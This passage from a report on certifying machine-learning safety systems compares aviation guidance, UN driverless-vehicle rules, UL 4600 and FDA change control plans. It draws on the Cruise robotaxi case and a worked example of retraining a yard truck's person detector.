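Developers also need to know which methods will satisfy an authority. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing a standard for this, ARP6983/ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

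The first issue of the standard covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, and only up to level C, so developers can't use it if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. Aviation classifies a failure that kills one or a few people as hazardous, which means level B, so the standard wouldn't cover a function like the yard's person detector. Aviation's rules on dividing levels would let a designer try to split the function between two independent items at level C, such as a camera detector and a laser scanner. The authority would then want evidence that the two don't miss the same people.

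EASA is mainly concerned that the draft will arrive too late for EASA's own rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the committee focuses more on how developers build a model than on how good the finished model is. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA expects applicants to measure instead, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data. The FAA has a point, because a team can follow a good process and still produce a poor model. But an error rate is only as trustworthy as the test data behind it, so the FAA also has to look at how the team collected that data.

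### What aviation authorities have accepted so far

The FAA prefers to learn from small projects before it writes general rules. The best-documented one is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. The pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, so the function is at level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets objectives.

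Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on how Collins could show that the function complies with the rules, and the FAA recorded this in an approved "issue paper". The agreement covers only this function and is not a general permission for neural networks. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford of Collins concludes that there is no need to "reinvent assurance", because engineers can verify a feature by its behaviour, whatever technology it uses. That may be true at level D, where the standard requires little. This approach has not been tried at level B, where the missing links between requirements and code would matter far more.

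In Europe, EASA has been applying its guidance to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. One candidate was a system from the Swiss company Daedalean that spots other aircraft in camera images and assists the single pilot of a small plane. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company hoped for certification by early 2025. When Scerri asked that summer how the company would certify its tools, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur was still describing a certification method developed with EASA and the FAA. All these systems advise a pilot, who makes the decision, and EASA does not currently accept ML at levels A or B.

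### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for self-driving vehicles. It adopted two texts because countries certify vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and trucks, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Work on the rules took roughly ten years, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

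A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of documented and audited processes for finding and controlling risks from design to scrapping. It then writes a safety case to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, each vehicle carries a recorder so that investigators don't have to rely on the company's account.

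The system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as the average driver. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, matching them would take 550 million miles. Manufacturers will therefore have to argue from particular situations, such as how quickly a careful driver would react when a child runs into the road.

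UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, came out in April 2020 and also centres on a safety case. It lists many things a developer might forget and calls for an independent assessor to check that the case deals with them. It sets no miss rate or pass mark, so the developer has to propose and defend its own. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An assessor who finds a gap can withhold a favourable report but can't keep a vehicle off the road.

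| | EASA's approach | UN Regulation 185 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Aviation authority | Vehicle approval authority | Independent assessor |
| Main evidence | Objectives for data, training and testing, scaled to the assurance level | Management system, safety case and tests | Safety case |
| Limit on what ML may do | No functions at levels A or B at first | None, as the system does all the driving | None |
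| Operation with nobody on board or watching | Covered only in draft guidance | Allowed | Allowed |
| After approval | Monitoring, with updates through a controlled process | Monitoring and reports to the authority | Indicators that test whether the claims still hold |

Aviation has reasons to be stricter than the car industry. An airliner with 300 passengers can't stop in the way a car usually can. Airliners are also already so safe that a new component could make them only slightly safer but much more dangerous, whereas human drivers leave plenty of room for improvement.

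### Safety cases or fixed tests

The UN rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The limits of testing support that choice. If a yard truck stops for a dummy in all 20 of an authority's tests, the 3/n rule shows only that its failure rate is at most 15%, with 95% confidence. Developers also know a published test in advance, so if it uses pale dummies in daylight, they can train their model until it never fails on one. And a list of tests covers only the dangerous situations its writers thought of.

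Fixed tests still have advantages. Anyone can repeat them and get the same result, they allow a fair comparison between two manufacturers, and well-written documents cannot make up for a truck that hits the dummy. A small company can also see what it has to achieve. The UN draft keeps some of these advantages by letting authorities run their own confirmatory tests. China is basing its national rules on the UN draft but adding more detailed provisions.

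The larger worry is that authorities may be unable to judge a safety case at all. A case for a driverless vehicle may depend on statistics, the make-up of a training set and the realism of a simulator, and the manufacturer will usually know more about all of them than the official who reads it. An international team that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's certification in 2019 found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Hiring an outside assessor doesn't always help. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had also failed in its role.

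Regulation 185 sets requirements for the competence of authorities. In answer to a question from Switzerland, Britain's representative said these apply only to authorities that grant approvals, not to those that receive them. Under the UN system, countries that apply a regulation generally accept each other's approvals, so a weak decision in one country can put vehicles on the roads of many others. The drafting group has left a review of this mutual recognition for later. In September 2026, regulators were still revising the group's guide to interpreting the rules. EASA advises aviation authorities to form teams with expertise in data, security, law and human factors, and to decide early what they can review themselves and what needs an independent assessment.

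Safety cases and fixed tests therefore work best together. The case sets out why the vehicle should be safe in situations that nobody can stage, and a few surprise tests show whether it behaves as predicted. Aviation is moving slightly in this direction. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried an argument-based method for the FAA on an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway.

### How Cruise lost its permits

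On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, but its software mistook the impact for a collision on its side, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

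Pulling over after a crash was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the car could not reliably detect whether anyone was. The designers had treated pulling over as the safe fallback, and it is a sensible rule in most cases because it clears the road.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, less than three months after another state agency had allowed Cruise to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. The Department concluded that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to show the whole video, but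 that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that staff who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them for a software update, which could address the first of the Department's reasons but not the second. An authority that approves a system based on a safety case depends on the company to report what goes wrong afterwards. If the authority stops believing the company, it loses part of the evidence for every other claim in the case. Cruise later paid penalties for incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

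### When an approval no longer fits the system

Cruise's permits ended because an authority acted. An approval can also stay in force on paper after the evidence behind it has stopped applying.

Retraining is the clearest case, because it produces a different model. Even a small amount of new data can change any of the learned parameters, and an engineer can't tell from them which people the new version will fail to detect. Changing the equipment can have the same effect without retraining. Under EASA's guidance, a developer that moves a model to a different computer has to work out which assurance objectives to check again, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research group, set out to answer several questions in its project on certifying ML, including how much retraining a new camera requires.

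New operating conditions fall outside the claim that the authority accepted. If the yard company starts a night shift, its approval for daytime work does not cover the detector's performance under floodlights.

Drift is harder to notice because nobody decides on it. Conditions change gradually as a supplier introduces darker overalls, camera lenses get scratched, or more mechanics kneel beside the lanes. The company can monitor drift by counting how often the scanner stops a truck for someone the detector missed. With 19,000 crossings a week and one miss in 1,000, it should see about 19 such stops a week. It could set an alarm at 33. Chance alone would trigger the alarm about once in seven years, but if the miss rate doubled, the alarm would have an 83% chance of going off within the first week. The count leaves out anyone whom both the detector and the scanner miss.

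A single fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules.

### Continuous assurance and changes agreed in advance

Companies would put off fixing known faults if every change required a full new certification, but the approval would soon be meaningless if no change did. Continuous assurance aims to keep the assurance case up to date as the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three phases. During design, engineers link each claim to its evidence and record roughly what that evidence would cost to produce again. During operation, monitors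 reopen a claim if an assumption fails or if confidence in the claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95. After a change, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers renew the evidence for the last two groups, taking cost and danger into account.

They have built only part of the first phase, and illustrate it with a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Their program rewrites parts of the argument whenever the results of one kind of mathematical analysis change. This saves clerical work, and earlier research they cite found that maintaining safety cases by hand was costly and prone to error. But the impact analysis can follow only recorded links. If nobody recorded that the scanner's evidence depends on which people the detector misses, the program will still mark the scanner's claim as valid after the detector changes.

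The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance, by approving a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

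The plan for a hypothetical program that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain the program for two new scanner models. It would specify where the new scans come from, who labels them, how many bleeds the new version must find, and how hospitals will hear about the update. If the new version finds too few bleeds, the manufacturer keeps the old one. The plan can't cover using the program to look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

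The FDA approves such a plan without seeing the future models, so a great deal depends on the tests in the protocol. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a manufacturer tries 20 inadequate models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a company tests every update on the same scans, its developers may unintentionally tune the system to those scans. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts, requires new test data and counts failures as well as successes. It should also compare each version with the one the FDA originally approved, because if each update could be 1% worse than the last, the twentieth could be much worse than the first.

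Transport has nothing as developed yet. EASA would require a controlled process for updates, and the UN drafting group has listed the question of which updates need a new approval as future work.

### Retraining the yard's detector

After a near miss with a mechanic on a wheeled board, the yard company collects 5,000 images of people in that position and has the manufacturer retrain the detector. Suppose that the company, the manufacturer and the bodies that accepted the trucks had agreed on a change plan. The update would then go through these steps:

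1. The manufacturer gives the new version a number, freezes it, and records which images it added and who labelled them.
2. The company checks whether the plan covers the change. It does if the cameras, the speeds and the operational design domain are the same. If the update were also meant to let the trucks work at night, the company would have to go back to the assessor and the inspectorate.
3. Engineers go through the assurance case and sort its claims, as in the table below.
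4. They renew the evidence for every claim that is no longer valid or has become uncertain.
5. The new version runs on all 20 trucks for two weeks while the old one still controls the brakes. Engineers look at everyone whom one version found and the other missed, over about 38,000 crossings.
6. The safety director decides, and signs. The new version first controls two trucks, then all of them.

| Claim | After retraining | What the company does |
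|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the people in the yard | Uncertain, because the near miss revealed a gap | Adds the new posture and asks the mechanics what else is missing |
| The detector meets the requirements | Invalid | Tests it on 3,700 new crossings that no developer has seen, and on each posture separately |
| The trucks match the tested system | Invalid | Replays the test images on a truck's computer and updates the version check |
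| The scanner stops the truck for people the detector misses | Uncertain, because the new detector misses different people | Repeats the dummy trials for the situations in which the new version fails |
| The brakes stop the truck in 7.9 metres at 20 km/h | Valid | Nothing |

The fourth claim is the easiest to overlook, because nobody has changed the scanner. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 2.5% chance of passing the 3,700-crossing test without a miss. If the company updates the detector every three months for five years, and all 20 candidates are that poor, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The plan should therefore require a longer test than the first approval did, or require the company to investigate a failed candidate rather than simply try again.

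Starting with two trucks protects people only against large errors. Those trucks have about 1,900 crossings a week, so a detector that misses one person in 1,000 will miss about two people a week. If the new version is ten times worse, the company will see 19 scanner stops and know at once. If it is twice as bad, the company will see four, which could easily be chance. Detecting that smaller change will take the whole fleet's weekly count. If that count reaches 33, the trucks go back to the old version, at reduced speed and away from the repair area, because the old version still can't reliably find a mechanic on a wheeled board.
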